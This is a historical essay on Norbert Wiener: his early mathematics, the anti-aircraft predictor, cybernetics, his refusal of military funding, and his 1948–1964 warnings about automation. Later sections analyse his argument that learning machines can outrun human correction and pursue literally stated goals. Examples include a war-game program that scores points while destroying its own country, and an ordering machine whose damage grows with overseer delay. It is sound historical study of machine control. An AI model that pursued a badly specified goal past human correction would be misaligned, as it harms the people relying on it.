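# Norbert Wiener's Professional Isolation after 1950 and the Reception of His Warnings about Machines

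## Norbert Wiener and cybernetics up to 1950

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who spent almost all his working life at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From 1948 until his death, he also warned the public that automatic machines could put people out of work and could pursue badly chosen goals faster than anyone could correct them. In the same years he refused military money and broke with his closest collaborators, and the founders of artificial intelligence kept their distance from him. It is disputed how much the reception of his warnings depended on this isolation and how much on the arguments themselves.

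### From prodigy to mathematician

Wiener's father, Leo, taught Slavic languages at Harvard and schooled his son at home in languages, mathematics and science. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing a biography of Wiener in The New York Review of Books, writes that Leo began lessons in an easy tone but became furious at the boy's first mathematical mistake. Norbert entered Tufts College at eleven, graduated at fourteen and had a Harvard doctorate at eighteen. Leo meanwhile told newspapers and magazines that his son had no unusual gifts, only better training. Norbert later wrote that the public would conclude that "my failures were my own but my successes were my father's."

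Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, recounts that Wiener began graduate work in zoology, proved unsuited to the laboratory and moved to philosophy. A fellowship then took him to Cambridge, England, to study logic with Bertrand Russell, where G. H. Hardy's lectures did much to turn him toward mathematics. In 1919 he joined the mathematics department at MIT, which was then famous for engineering but not a major centre of mathematical research, and he stayed there until his death.

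Wiener made his name among mathematicians with his work on Brownian motion, the jittery path of a small particle in a fluid. Wiener measure gives the probability that a randomly chosen continuous path has a given property. It assumes that the particle's displacement over any time interval is independent of its earlier path and follows a bell curve whose variance equals the length of the interval. Wiener proved that, with probability one, such a path has no definite direction at any moment, which agreed with what the physicist Jean Perrin had reported of real particles.

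Few people noticed Wiener's early work at first, and Segal says those who did lived outside the United States. Wiener's later work in other parts of analysis brought him wider recognition, and Segal ranks him close to first in the world in a major part of the field in the late 1930s. He therefore already had a scientific reputation before his work on cybernetics.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

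On 20 September 1940, with German aircraft bombing Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, and asked for some way to be of use. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, quotes the letter, which also contained ideas for improving Bush's calculating machine, the differential analyzer. This was an analog machine, which represented quantities by continuously varying physical magnitudes. In the same year Wiener sent Bush a memorandum proposing a digital computer, which would represent numbers by discrete symbols. It would use electronic tubes, the binary scale and a fast erasable memory, and would need no human intervention between the entry of the data and the result. Bush's organisation gave the proposal low priority. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, pointed out that later machines had all these features, though he claimed only a share in ideas that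 were current at the time.

Wiener did get support for work on anti-aircraft guns. A shell might take twenty seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner had to aim at where the aircraft would be by then. The simplest method was to extend its course in a straight line, but this failed once the pilot began to dodge. Wiener reasoned that the pilot's choices were limited. A violent turn at high speed would knock him unconscious or break up the aircraft, the control surfaces took time to act, and a frightened man would probably fall back on the manoeuvres he had practised. The aircraft's future path was therefore uncertain but had statistical regularities that a machine could use to predict it.

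Wiener worked on this problem with the engineer Julian Bigelow. In simplified form, let f(t) be the aircraft's position at time t, and suppose the guns must be aimed at where it will be a seconds later. The predictor forms a weighted sum of past positions, ∫K(s)f(t − s)ds, where K(s) is the weight given to the position s seconds ago. The task is to choose the weights that minimize the average of the squared error, [f(t + a) − ∫K(s)f(t − s)ds]². Given the statistics of the track, the calculus of variations, which finds the function that minimizes or maximizes a quantity, yields an explicit answer. The statistics matter because no single set of weights suits every track. Wiener and Bigelow found that an apparatus tuned to follow smooth curves very closely went into long oscillations at the slightest roughness. The same method could also be used to design filters that recover a message from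 noise, and this became the more useful result.

The predictor failed as artillery equipment. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Wiener was working in a darkened MIT classroom in 1942, on a small government grant, trying without success to imitate a pilot's evasive manoeuvres by using a manually controlled spot of light to chase one that moved automatically. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison 2003), an interview that shares its title with Galison's earlier article, gives the best short account of the machine's performance. The predictor built up a statistical description of one pilot's motion during one run, and data from one pilot were of little use for predicting another. Visiting officials found its forecasts uncanny, but the forecasts were accurate for only a couple of seconds and too poor to use at ten.

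The army chose a simpler design from a rival group at the Bell Laboratories. According to Dyson, it wanted something it could mass-produce and put in the field quickly, and could not wait for Wiener and Bigelow's hardware. Wiener himself said that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight. Neither mentions the shortfall that Galison describes, and Asaro writes more bluntly in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the predictor never worked very well. Haste was probably a real reason, but the device was also inadequate because it was accurate for only two seconds and a shell flew for twenty. Dyson adds that neither system could reliably bring down aircraft before 1944, when the proximity fuse arrived and a shell no longer needed to hit its target to destroy it.

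### From thermostats to nerves

Wiener took from the project the principle of feedback, in which the result of one action governs the next. Engineers already knew it well. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and compares it with the setting. It turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off when the room reaches the setting. (Engineers call this feedback negative because the correction opposes the error.) The device does not need to forecast how many windows someone will open, since it responds to whatever error appears. The principle was old, and Mindell's *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996) begins its history of control engineering with the governor of the steam engine, whose spinning balls swing outward as the engine speeds up and so close the valve that admits steam.

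Feedback can also make a system unstable if the correction is too strong or comes too late. The system overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, and may end up oscillating violently, which engineers call hunting. Wiener's example was a ship's steering gear that throws the rudder from side to side until the gear breaks down.

Wiener and Bigelow came to think that human movement also depends on feedback. Someone who picks up a pencil does not know which muscles to contract or decide on each contraction. The hand moves so that the remaining distance keeps shrinking, and the nervous system needs a continual report of how far there is still to go. Patients with ataxia lack this feedback because they have lost the sense of where their limbs are, and they cannot pick up the pencil without watching what they are doing. Wiener and Bigelow wondered whether there was also an illness that looked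 like too much feedback, in which a patient reaching for a pencil would overshoot and swing back and forth out of control.

Wiener and Julian Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist then at Harvard Medical School, whether any disorder made voluntary movements oscillate like a ship's rudder that keeps overcorrecting, a fault engineers call hunting. Wiener had attended Rosenblueth's monthly dinners on scientific method for years. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was such a disorder, called purpose tremor, and that it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum. Wiener took this as very significant confirmation of their hypothesis that feedback controls at least some voluntary movement. It was a good guess, but the resemblance between the tremor and a hunting rudder shows only that the same mechanism could be at work in both.

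Wiener and Rosenblueth ran a firmer test in 1946, in experiments on cats in Mexico. They loaded a thigh muscle until a tap made it contract rhythmically, then calculated the rhythm from the speed of nerve conduction, using the methods engineers use to predict hunting. The calculated rate was about 13.9 contractions a second. Observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but were mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener thought the agreement was excellent, but the two men put off full publication until they had repeated the work.

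In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called an act purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning some final condition in relation to another object or event. The definition makes no reference to an inner state of mind, so it applies as readily to a self-steering torpedo as to a person. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the whole field began with this extension of a familiar engineering idea to animals and people.

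In 1950, as Najafi and Galison relate, the philosopher Richard Taylor of Brown University objected that the definition of purpose excluded nothing. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful, and so would a roulette wheel with a lead weight on its rim. Wiener and a colleague accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful, but replied that it is passive, whereas a guided missile is active. This reply keeps the definition consistent, but the interesting distinction becomes the one between active and passive objects. Anyone who uses "purpose" in its ordinary sense has little reason to be satisfied with that.

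### The circle around Wiener

Cybernetics was as much about messages as about feedback. Wiener and Bigelow had concluded that control and communication were one problem, because a correction is only as good as the information behind it, whether that information travels through a wire or a nerve. Wiener measured information by the choice it settles, with a single decision between two equally probable alternatives as the unit. He acknowledged that others, including Claude Shannon of the Bell Laboratories, had reached the same idea at about the same time.

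The people who joined him came mostly from outside mathematics. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist at the University of Illinois, heard Rosenblueth present the ideas of the joint paper at a New York meeting in 1942. Walter Pitts, a young logician, was working with McCulloch. Jerome Lettvin, a doctor at Boston City Hospital and a close friend of Pitts, met Wiener in the summer of 1943 and persuaded Pitts to come to Boston. By that autumn Pitts was at MIT, where Wiener showed him vacuum tubes and explained that they could be used to build the circuits in Pitts's diagrams of nerve cells.

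The diagrams came from "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", which McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943. They treated a nerve cell as a switch that fires only if enough signals reach it within a short time. They proved that networks of such cells can carry out any logical operation built from "and", "or" and "not". Since engineers were already using the same logic to design switching circuits, one notation could now describe both a brain and a computing machine.

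John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was the most influential of these allies and was then turning to the design of computers. He and Wiener called a meeting at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44, at which physiologists, computer designers and mathematicians explained their problems to one another. When von Neumann began building his own computer in 1946, he hired Bigelow as chief engineer on Wiener's recommendation. That November he wrote Wiener a long letter about how one might study the brain, expressing "an intense need that we discuss the subject extensively with each other."

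The Princeton group became the nucleus of the Macy conferences, ten meetings held between 1946 and 1953 and funded by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation. McCulloch organized and chaired them. About twenty people attended each two-day meeting, where they presented informal papers, argued and ate together in the hope of learning each other's vocabularies. Psychologists and social scientists came too, including the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, who urged Wiener to give much of his energy to social problems. Although he would soon write a popular book on cybernetics and society, he declined, arguing that social statistics cover periods too short, under conditions that change too fast, for his mathematics to be useful.

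### Wiener in 1950

Wiener coined the name "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947 from the Greek for steersman, which is also, through Latin, the origin of "governor". A Paris publisher had asked him for a book, and he wrote it largely in Mexico. *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948 and became a best seller, despite pages of mathematics and a text that he later admitted was full of misprints. *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular account without the equations, followed in 1950 and also sold well. Together the two books set out his warnings about automatic machinery to readers who already knew of him as the scientist who had announced in January 1947 that he would do no more work for the military.

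Wiener's scientific claim to the field was more open to question. Asaro counts at least three independent discoveries of the same set of concepts, and Segal values cybernetics for its breadth, coherence and usefulness as a guide to experiment, not for any difficult technical achievement. Segal also judges that Wiener never again did mathematics at his prewar level. As a result, Wiener depended more on the group he had assembled.

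In 1950 that group looked strong. Wiener had discussed the fundamental ideas of cybernetics with Alan Turing in England in 1947. His Boston seminar drew engineers and physiologists, and the Rockefeller Foundation was funding a five-year arrangement under which he and Rosenblueth, by now in Mexico City, would spend half of every other year at each other's institutions. The largest plan was for McCulloch to leave Illinois, join Pitts and Lettvin at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics (RLE), and work with Wiener on how feedback operates in living nerve cells and brains. Wiener, then fifty-five, had given up biology as a student because he was clumsy at the bench, so he needed McCulloch and the others for the experiments.

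## What Wiener warned of, from 1948 to 1964

Wiener first warned about automatic machines in the last pages of the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he finished in Mexico City in November 1947. His warning started from an engineering point, that a fast computing machine could take in readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells instead of numbers, drive motors instead of printing results, and use strain gauges to register what the motors had done. A thermostat uses the same kind of feedback on a smaller scale. With enough feedback of this kind, a factory could run without workers on its assembly line. Wiener thought the automatic factory would arrive as soon as people put the kind of effort into it that they had put into radar during the war.

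### Machines as slave labour

Economically, such machines would be slaves. They would spare society the demoralizing effects of cruelty, but Wiener argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept the conditions of slave labour. No American labourer, he wrote, could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel at digging. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, and the second would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first, and skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second. But once the change was complete, "the average human being of mediocre attainments or less" would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

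Wiener's steam shovel example is sound, because nobody will hire a person for a job that a machine does for less than a person can live on. It is harder to extend the example to nearly all jobs. Machines would have to take over routine work faster than other paid work appeared, and Wiener estimated neither rate. He was less hostile to the machines than his comparison with slavery suggests, and said he did not know whether it would be good to rid people of menial tasks. He objected to judging the machines by the money they saved, and his answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling.

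Wiener took the argument to the trade unions. One or two senior people in the C.I.O., the federation of American industrial unions, gave him a sympathetic hearing, but neither he nor they could get any further. He blamed the training of union officials, who knew about disputes over pay and conditions but were unprepared for larger political and technical questions. In a letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers (online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*), he said that keeping quiet would only leave his ideas to people less friendly to organized labour. If Reuther did not take the matter up, Wiener would probably have to look for an industrial group with an honest labour policy, and he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough. In a 1949 essay that was not published at the time, he forecast "an industrial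 revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if automatic factories came to a society that still valued people as the existing factory system did, according to a New York Times article by John Markoff that BeyondTHC reposted.

Wiener thought that trying to suppress the new techniques would only leave them to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He thought scientists could instead explain the techniques to the public and keep their own work in fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of man and society would outweigh the help cybernetics gave to the concentration of power. Wiener called this "a very slight hope."

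Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, added predictions of when automation would spread and which trades it would affect. Canneries, steel-rolling mills, paper factories and chemical works already used automatic control. He expected assembly lines to follow, along with much office work, because a computing machine could take its cost accounts directly from the production line. He thought the corner grocery and the corner garage would escape, and that farm labourers would feel less pressure than factory hands. He expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years to become established, or less than five if a war with a power like Russia drew workers out of industry. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke."

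Unemployment on that scale did not come in the twenty years he allowed. His list of trades was sensible, but his forecast for the whole economy included no argument about new kinds of work. It also relied on his low opinion of industrialists, whom he expected to take a quick profit and get out before the crash reached them. Industrialists listened to him anyway. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes him as guest of honour at a New York dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, where he gave what the magazine called his "standard warning" that automatic factories might come too quickly.

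### What changed between 1950 and 1954

Wiener revised *The Human Use of Human Beings* for a second edition in 1954. By then he had taken part in two large meetings with business managers and found many of them aware of the social dangers. He wrote that he was no longer as thoroughly pessimistic as he had been in 1950, but he kept the forecast of mass unemployment on the same page.

Steve Heims, a physicist and later Wiener's biographer, compared the two editions in his introduction to the 1989 reprint and found larger changes. In 1950 Wiener presented the book as a protest against the inhuman use of human beings, especially in organizations where all orders come from above and none return. In 1954 he built it around the view that science deals in probabilities, which he credited to the physicist Willard Gibbs. The first edition ended with an attack on Cold War America. Wiener compared the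 FBI, as a political censor, to the Soviet secret police, and he called teachers' loyalty oaths and congressional committees a new inquisition. Most of this was missing from the 1954 edition, as were passages on the depletion of resources and on traces of carcinogens in synthetic food.

Heims regrets the loss of the first edition's bluntness. He is not surprised that a publisher preferred a different emphasis in 1954, the year hearings labelled J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the atomic bomb laboratory, a security risk. He also says that Wiener was busy with a lecture tour of India and several other projects and paid little attention to the revision, though he must have agreed to it. Heims cites no correspondence with the publisher, so his explanation is only a plausible guess. The revision mainly cut Wiener's political commentary, and the 1954 text still contains a full case against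 handing decisions to machines.

### Handing over decisions

Wiener began that case with chess. He thought a computer could examine every line of play two moves ahead and choose among them by a rough scoring method. Claude Shannon had improved on this scheme and suggested that such a machine might be a first step toward one that evaluates military situations. Wiener also quoted a review of *Cybernetics* in Le Monde by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle. Dubarle had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that would collect information on markets and public opinion, predict how people would behave and work out the best policy for the state.

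Wiener distinguished between constraints, which permanently fix features of a learning machine's behaviour, and preferences, which allow exceptions. If the designer makes the rules of chess constraints, the machine can improve its tactics and will still be playing chess, but if the designer leaves the rules open to learning, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something completely different.

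He then wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn is literal-minded, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, which grants wishes to the letter. He compared a machine that can learn to the genie whom the fisherman lets out of the bottle in the *Arabian Nights*, because nothing obliges it to decide as people would. In both cases, Wiener wrote, people who pass a choice to the machine remain responsible for the result. He thought Americans especially likely to forget this because they had plenty of know-how but little "know-what," his word for judgment about which purposes to pursue. He gave the example of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano because its mechanism fascinated him, though he had no interest in the music.

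Wiener also applied the warning to bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood if they used people as cogs and levers. The extension was reasonable, since a company can also pursue a target after the target has stopped serving anyone's interests. But it was loose, because the people in a company can object or resign, and Wiener did not say how far this reduces the danger.

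### The argument of 1960

On 27 December 1959 Wiener lectured in Chicago at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, published the text in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. It barely discusses jobs. Wiener was now concerned with machines that learn, and he set out to refute the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he argued that they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task.

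His evidence was the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Checkers is too complicated for a player to work out every line to the end, so a program gives each legal move a score, such as

score = a × (pieces) + b × (mobility) + c × (command of the board),

and plays the move with the highest total. If the weights a, b and c never change, a trick that beats the program once will always beat it. A learning program keeps a record of past games, stops from time to time to calculate which weights would best have distinguished the wins from the losses, and then plays on with the new weights. After ten to twenty hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. He concluded that learning machines escape the completely effective control of their makers.

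Wiener then returned to ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles but no feedback from his limbs. Similarly, a person in charge of a machine may have a working off switch but no information about when to use it.

The argument of the article can be set out as follows:

1. A machine that learns adopts policies that its designer did not foresee and does not, at the time, understand.
2. Such a machine can act faster than people can follow what it is doing.
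3. People can correct a course of action only if they are able to change it and find out in time that it needs changing.
4. Therefore, if the machine's actions are irrevocable, people cannot rely on correcting it once it has started.
5. If people describe their purpose incompletely to an agency as foreign to them as a machine, they should expect unsatisfactory results.
6. Therefore, before they start the machine, they should be quite sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

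The argument's great strength is that it does not require the machine to be more intelligent than its makers or to have a will of its own. The first premise has the weakest evidence, because a programmer who loses to his own checkers program has shown only that he cannot predict its moves. He can still read the weights, alter them or switch the computer off. Samuel disputed Wiener's inference in print later in 1960. The conclusion is also very demanding, because people who tend to describe their purposes incompletely can seldom be quite sure that they have described them well. Keeping some means of interfering with the machine would be more practical, but Wiener discussed this only in his last book.

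An invented example shows how delay increases the damage. Suppose a machine orders stock for a warehouse, placing one $50 order a second, and its overseer takes ten minutes to notice that the orders are wrong. By then the machine has placed 600 wrong orders worth $30,000. If the overseer needs five more minutes to find out how to stop it, it will have placed 900 orders worth $45,000. The number of wrong orders is the rate of action multiplied by the delay, so a machine twice as fast does twice the damage under the same overseer. If each wrong order also makes the next one 1 per cent larger, the damage grows faster still, and the six-hundredth order is nearly 400 times the size of the first.

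Speed would matter much less if the supplier accepted cancellations for a day, because the owner could then simply cancel the 900 orders. This is why the word "irrevocable" matters so much in the fourth step. The owner could also make the machine stop after every 100 orders until the overseer had checked them. It could then never place more than 100 wrong orders before a check, but it would work for 100 seconds and wait for 600, so it would run at a seventh of its full speed. An owner who bought the machine for its speed would be tempted to remove the check.

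In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automatic bottle factory sets it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine is not especially fast, but news from the market reaches the owner late. Wiener noted that difficulties arise whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He also applied this to science, where fifty years are like a day in one person's life and a scientist can see only a small part of what his work will lead to.

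The gravest example was nuclear war. Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Gathering enough experience from real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival.

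Other parts of the article are less rigorous. Wiener compared the levels of strategy in chess with Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of logical types, which adds little to the argument. He also compared the machine to a slave, whose owner wants him to be both intelligent and obedient, and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But those slaves had wishes of their own, while the machine in the rest of the article has only the purpose its makers gave it and is dangerous because it follows that purpose too faithfully.

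### Wishes taken literally

Wiener developed this last point in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. He wrote in the preface that unemployment from automation was no longer conjectural, but he gave no figures and hardly returned to the subject. He also gave a more careful account of the checkers program and made a more modest claim about it than he had in 1960. By his own account, Samuel was no expert, and with a little more instruction and practice he could beat the program again. Wiener still thought it important that the program had won consistently for a time, and that it had learned to do so by a method no different in principle from a human player's.

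The main argument of the book is that automatic machines, like magic in folklore, give people what they ask for, which may be very different from what they intend. Wiener illustrated this with the story of the monkey's paw. A sergeant-major back from India shows an English family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. A man from the son's factory then arrives to say that the son has died in an accident there and that the company, without accepting responsibility, is offering £200 in sympathy. The parents wish for their son to come back, hear a knocking in the dark, and use the third wish to send the ghost away.

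A machine that plays to win will likewise ignore everything except winning as its programmer has defined it. Suppose, to invent another example, that a war-game program has to choose between a plan that scores 70 points and leaves its own country standing and one that scores 71 and destroys the country. If victory depends only on points, the program will choose the second. Wiener said the programmer has to include survival in the definition of victory.

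In the 1954 text, Wiener had called machines that could not learn literal-minded and compared those that could to the genie. By 1964 he expected learning machines in particular to be literal-minded. The later view is better, because learning lets a machine find unexpected ways of meeting its target but leaves the target as the programmer wrote it.

The monkey's paw is an imperfect illustration, though. A merely literal paw could have produced £200 in many harmless ways. The one in the story kills the son because the holy man who enchanted it wanted to show the folly of defying fate. A literal machine has no such intention, and it does damage only if a damaging course happens to score best or is the first one it finds. Wiener had no way of estimating how often this would happen.

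Wiener explained that people usually avoid such disasters because they pursue their wishes through feedback and can turn back if something looks wrong. They lose that chance if the whole process goes on inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He was sceptical of fail-safe design, which makes equipment fail harmlessly, so that a broken pump, for example, empties itself instead of exploding. Such design works against dangers that someone has already recognized, and he doubted that people would recognize a remote threat of human extermination in time.

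The religious language of the book is mostly about motives. Wiener wrote that using automation for personal profit or to unleash nuclear war was a sin that should be called Simony, the old term for the sale of church offices, or Sorcery. He described "gadget worshipers" who admired machines partly because a machine could be blamed for a terrible decision. He compared this shifting of blame to the defence of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and to the blank cartridges that let each member of a firing squad think he might not have fired a fatal shot. He admitted at the outset that he had to do some violence to religious ideas to fit them to cybernetics. These passages are not about how machines work, and the literal-wish argument does not need a sinful owner, since the father in the story only wanted some money.

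Wiener advised dividing the work between people and machines. A machine can learn a task by itself only if there is an objective test of success, as there is in checkers. He saw no prospect of formal rules defining a good translation, so he proposed that a translating machine offer several versions of each sentence and that an expert linguist choose among them and train it. A medical machine could pick out evidence for a doctor, but he expected one that completed the diagnosis alone to cause many deaths sooner or later. He pointed out that this arrangement could not work for atomic war, because nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so there were no experts to correct the machine.

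## How refusing military work cut Wiener off from Cold War computing

When Wiener warned in 1960 that learning machines might help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, he had done no military work for about fifteen years. He had written to Vannevar Bush in 1940 to ask for war work, but he gave it up after the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945, and newspapers reported his decision in 1947. The Army and Navy were then paying for most of the new computing machines in the United States, so a mathematician who refused their money had little chance of helping to build one, though he could still write about computers.

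### The resignation letter

In the autumn of 1945 Wiener wrote a letter of resignation to the president of MIT. According to the historian Ronald Kline's encyclopedia entry, *Wiener, Norbert*, he planned to give up science because scientists now supplied the military with its weapons and had lost control of their own work. He may never have sent the letter. Since he left neither MIT nor science, it mainly shows how badly the atomic bombings had shaken him. It also shows that he had changed his mind more than a year before the public heard of it.

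That autumn, 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and MIT publicly called for international control of atomic energy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945). No treaty could settle Wiener's own question, which was whether he should go on doing research that might lead to other weapons.

### "A Scientist Rebels"

A research scientist working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company then wrote to Wiener. He wanted a copy of a paper Wiener had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, the government body that organized weapons research. *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) identifies the company as Boeing. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, calls the letter a 1946 Air Force request. This is probably a mistake, because Wiener advised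 his correspondent to apply to the government for the paper, which would have been odd advice to give the Air Force.

The Atlantic Monthly printed Wiener's answer in January 1947, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted it in February. *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947) begins with the custom that scholars give information to anyone who seriously asks for it. Wiener argued that the custom now needed limits, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving information was not always innocent. He did not want the military to set those limits, because its wartime secrecy rules had kept scientists apart even when they were working on the same project. He thought the same rules in peacetime would make scientists totally irresponsible and in the end kill science. He would therefore censor his own ideas, though he admitted this might sound arbitrary.

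Wiener refused because of what had happened with the atomic bomb. In his view, the scientists who worked on it had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He added that, in the present state of civilization, spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists."

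Wiener's claims about weapons were too sweeping. A guided missile can hit a bomber as well as a city, and he had spent part of the war trying to help gunners hit bombers. Knowing about a weapon also does not make its use practically certain. The armies of the Second World War knew about poison gas and hardly used it against each other in Europe. His point about trust is better, because it does not depend on what a particular weapon can do. Scientists lose control of a result once they hand it over, as the atomic scientists had found out too late.

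Wiener also withheld very little by refusing. The government owned the paper, and he conceded that the engineer could get it with enough effort, so he was protesting only "pro forma." But the request gave him an occasion to raise the moral question in public, and he drew other scientists' attention to his reply so that they could decide for themselves if they received similar requests.

His promise about future work was much harder to keep, as James Fenwick, a columnist for the Trotskyist paper Labor Action, saw within three months. In *Pure Science*, Fenwick (1947) called the letter the credo of an honest and courageous man, then asked whether suppressing some scientific information did not mean suppressing all of it, since nobody can tell in advance which results will have military uses. Wiener's own work had this problem. The mathematics he had developed to predict an aircraft's path could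 also separate a telephone message from noise, and he could not publish one use without disclosing the other.

Some of Fenwick's other objections are weaker. He asked how Wiener could oppose missiles yet condone the bombing of whole districts by aircraft, but Wiener had refused to take part in bombing defenceless people by any means. Fenwick also argued that it was unfair to blame the generals, because scientists, including Albert Einstein, had brought the idea of an atomic weapon to the government. Scientists had done so, but Wiener had blamed them as well.

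Fenwick's main objection was economic. He argued that research had become a collective enterprise that only big business and the government could afford, so one man's refusal could be no more than a "brave but utopian gesture." He correctly predicted what would happen to military research.

### The Harvard symposium

Wiener also refused to attend a symposium on computing machines that Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance held from 7 to 10 January 1947, and the press reported this refusal too. The host was Howard Aiken, whose Mark I calculator had been reserved for the Navy during the war, as Time reported when the machine was unveiled.

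Wiener did not object to Aiken's ideas. According to *The Preliminary Phase of the Princeton Meeting*, he wrote to John von Neumann on 17 October 1944 that he had just seen Aiken and was much impressed by how closely their views on the future of computing machines agreed. That conversation led to the Princeton meeting of mathematicians, engineers and physiologists in the winter of 1944–45, a year later than Wiener remembered when he wrote *Cybernetics*. Two years after the meeting, he refused to go to Aiken's laboratory because the Navy was paying.

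*A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947) lists the programme and the 336 registered participants, about thirty of them from MIT. Aiken's staff demonstrated the Mark I and showed its successor, the Mark II, which was about twelve times faster, cost some $400,000 and was going to the Navy's proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia. Jay Forrester of MIT spoke on high-speed electrostatic memory, and Herman Goldstine, who worked with von Neumann, spoke on how to write instructions for large machines. Julius Stratton, the director of RLE, chaired Goldstine's session. Alan Turing came from England and Claude Shannon from the Bell Laboratories, and Wiener's old collaborator Julian Bigelow also attended.

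The people who funded research also attended. Mina Rees, who ran the mathematics section of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy's agency for supporting science, chaired a session on numerical problems. Alan Waterman, the head of ONR's science planning, was on the programme for the last afternoon. Anyone who wanted money for a computer in 1947 had good reason to talk to them, and the meeting left plenty of time for conversation in small groups.

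Missing the symposium did not by itself leave Wiener uninformed. Reporters from Time, Newsweek and the New York Herald Tribune had registered, the organizers planned to publish the papers and discussion, and Wiener talked with Turing in England the same year. Von Neumann is not on the register either, but Goldstine and Bigelow went from his project in Princeton. Wiener had no such project, and by staying away he missed a chance to find money and engineers for one, though he had decided that he did not want them on those terms.

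### From secrecy to publicity

In August 1947 Wiener turned from weapons to patronage, arguing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the armed services were not fit to distribute charity to education and science. *Military support of American science, a danger?* (Ridenour and Einstein, 1947) discussed the same concern in the same issue. Wiener later wrote a sequel to his Atlantic letter for the Bulletin, "A Rebellious Scientist after Two Years," and in July 1950 he published an article in the Atlantic against the hydrogen bomb.

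Triclot finds little in these protests that was unique to Wiener. Wiener wrote many of them before the Korean War began, and they largely agreed with the views of the Federation of American Scientists, the movement that had come out of the atomic bomb project. Many scientists supported international control of weapons, but fewer also turned down military funding.

In January 1947 Wiener proposed to keep dangerous knowledge to himself, but by November, when he finished the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he had decided that suppression would not work. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (Technology and Society, 2017), he described this as a turn from the greatest secrecy to "a position of the greatest publicity." He now thought he had a duty to tell people what the machines made possible, including the automatic factory.

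Triclot thinks the new position was fragile. Wiener knew that inventions no longer came from isolated individuals, so it was unclear how far one inventor could be responsible for what others would soon have discovered anyway. But the change removed most of the difficulty that Fenwick had noticed, because Wiener no longer had to guess which theorem might one day guide a missile. He could publish his work and still refuse to do military research or take military grants, whatever other people discovered.

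### Who paid for the machines

The rule severely limited Wiener because so much of American science had come to depend on military money. Fenwick reported that Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war, and the contracts continued after it ended. In an October 1946 speech quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, the physicist Philip Morrison said that one or more of the armed services had supported half of the papers at a recent meeting of the American Physical Society, and that some schools drew 90 per cent of their research support from the Navy.

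Computing depended on the armed services even more. J. H. Curtiss of the National Bureau of Standards added to the report on the Harvard symposium a list of digital machines with government backing. Ten were finished or nearly so, and the Army or Navy had a hand in nine of them. The tenth belonged to the government's aeronautical research committee. He also listed eight projects still under way:

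| Project, early 1947 | Place | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
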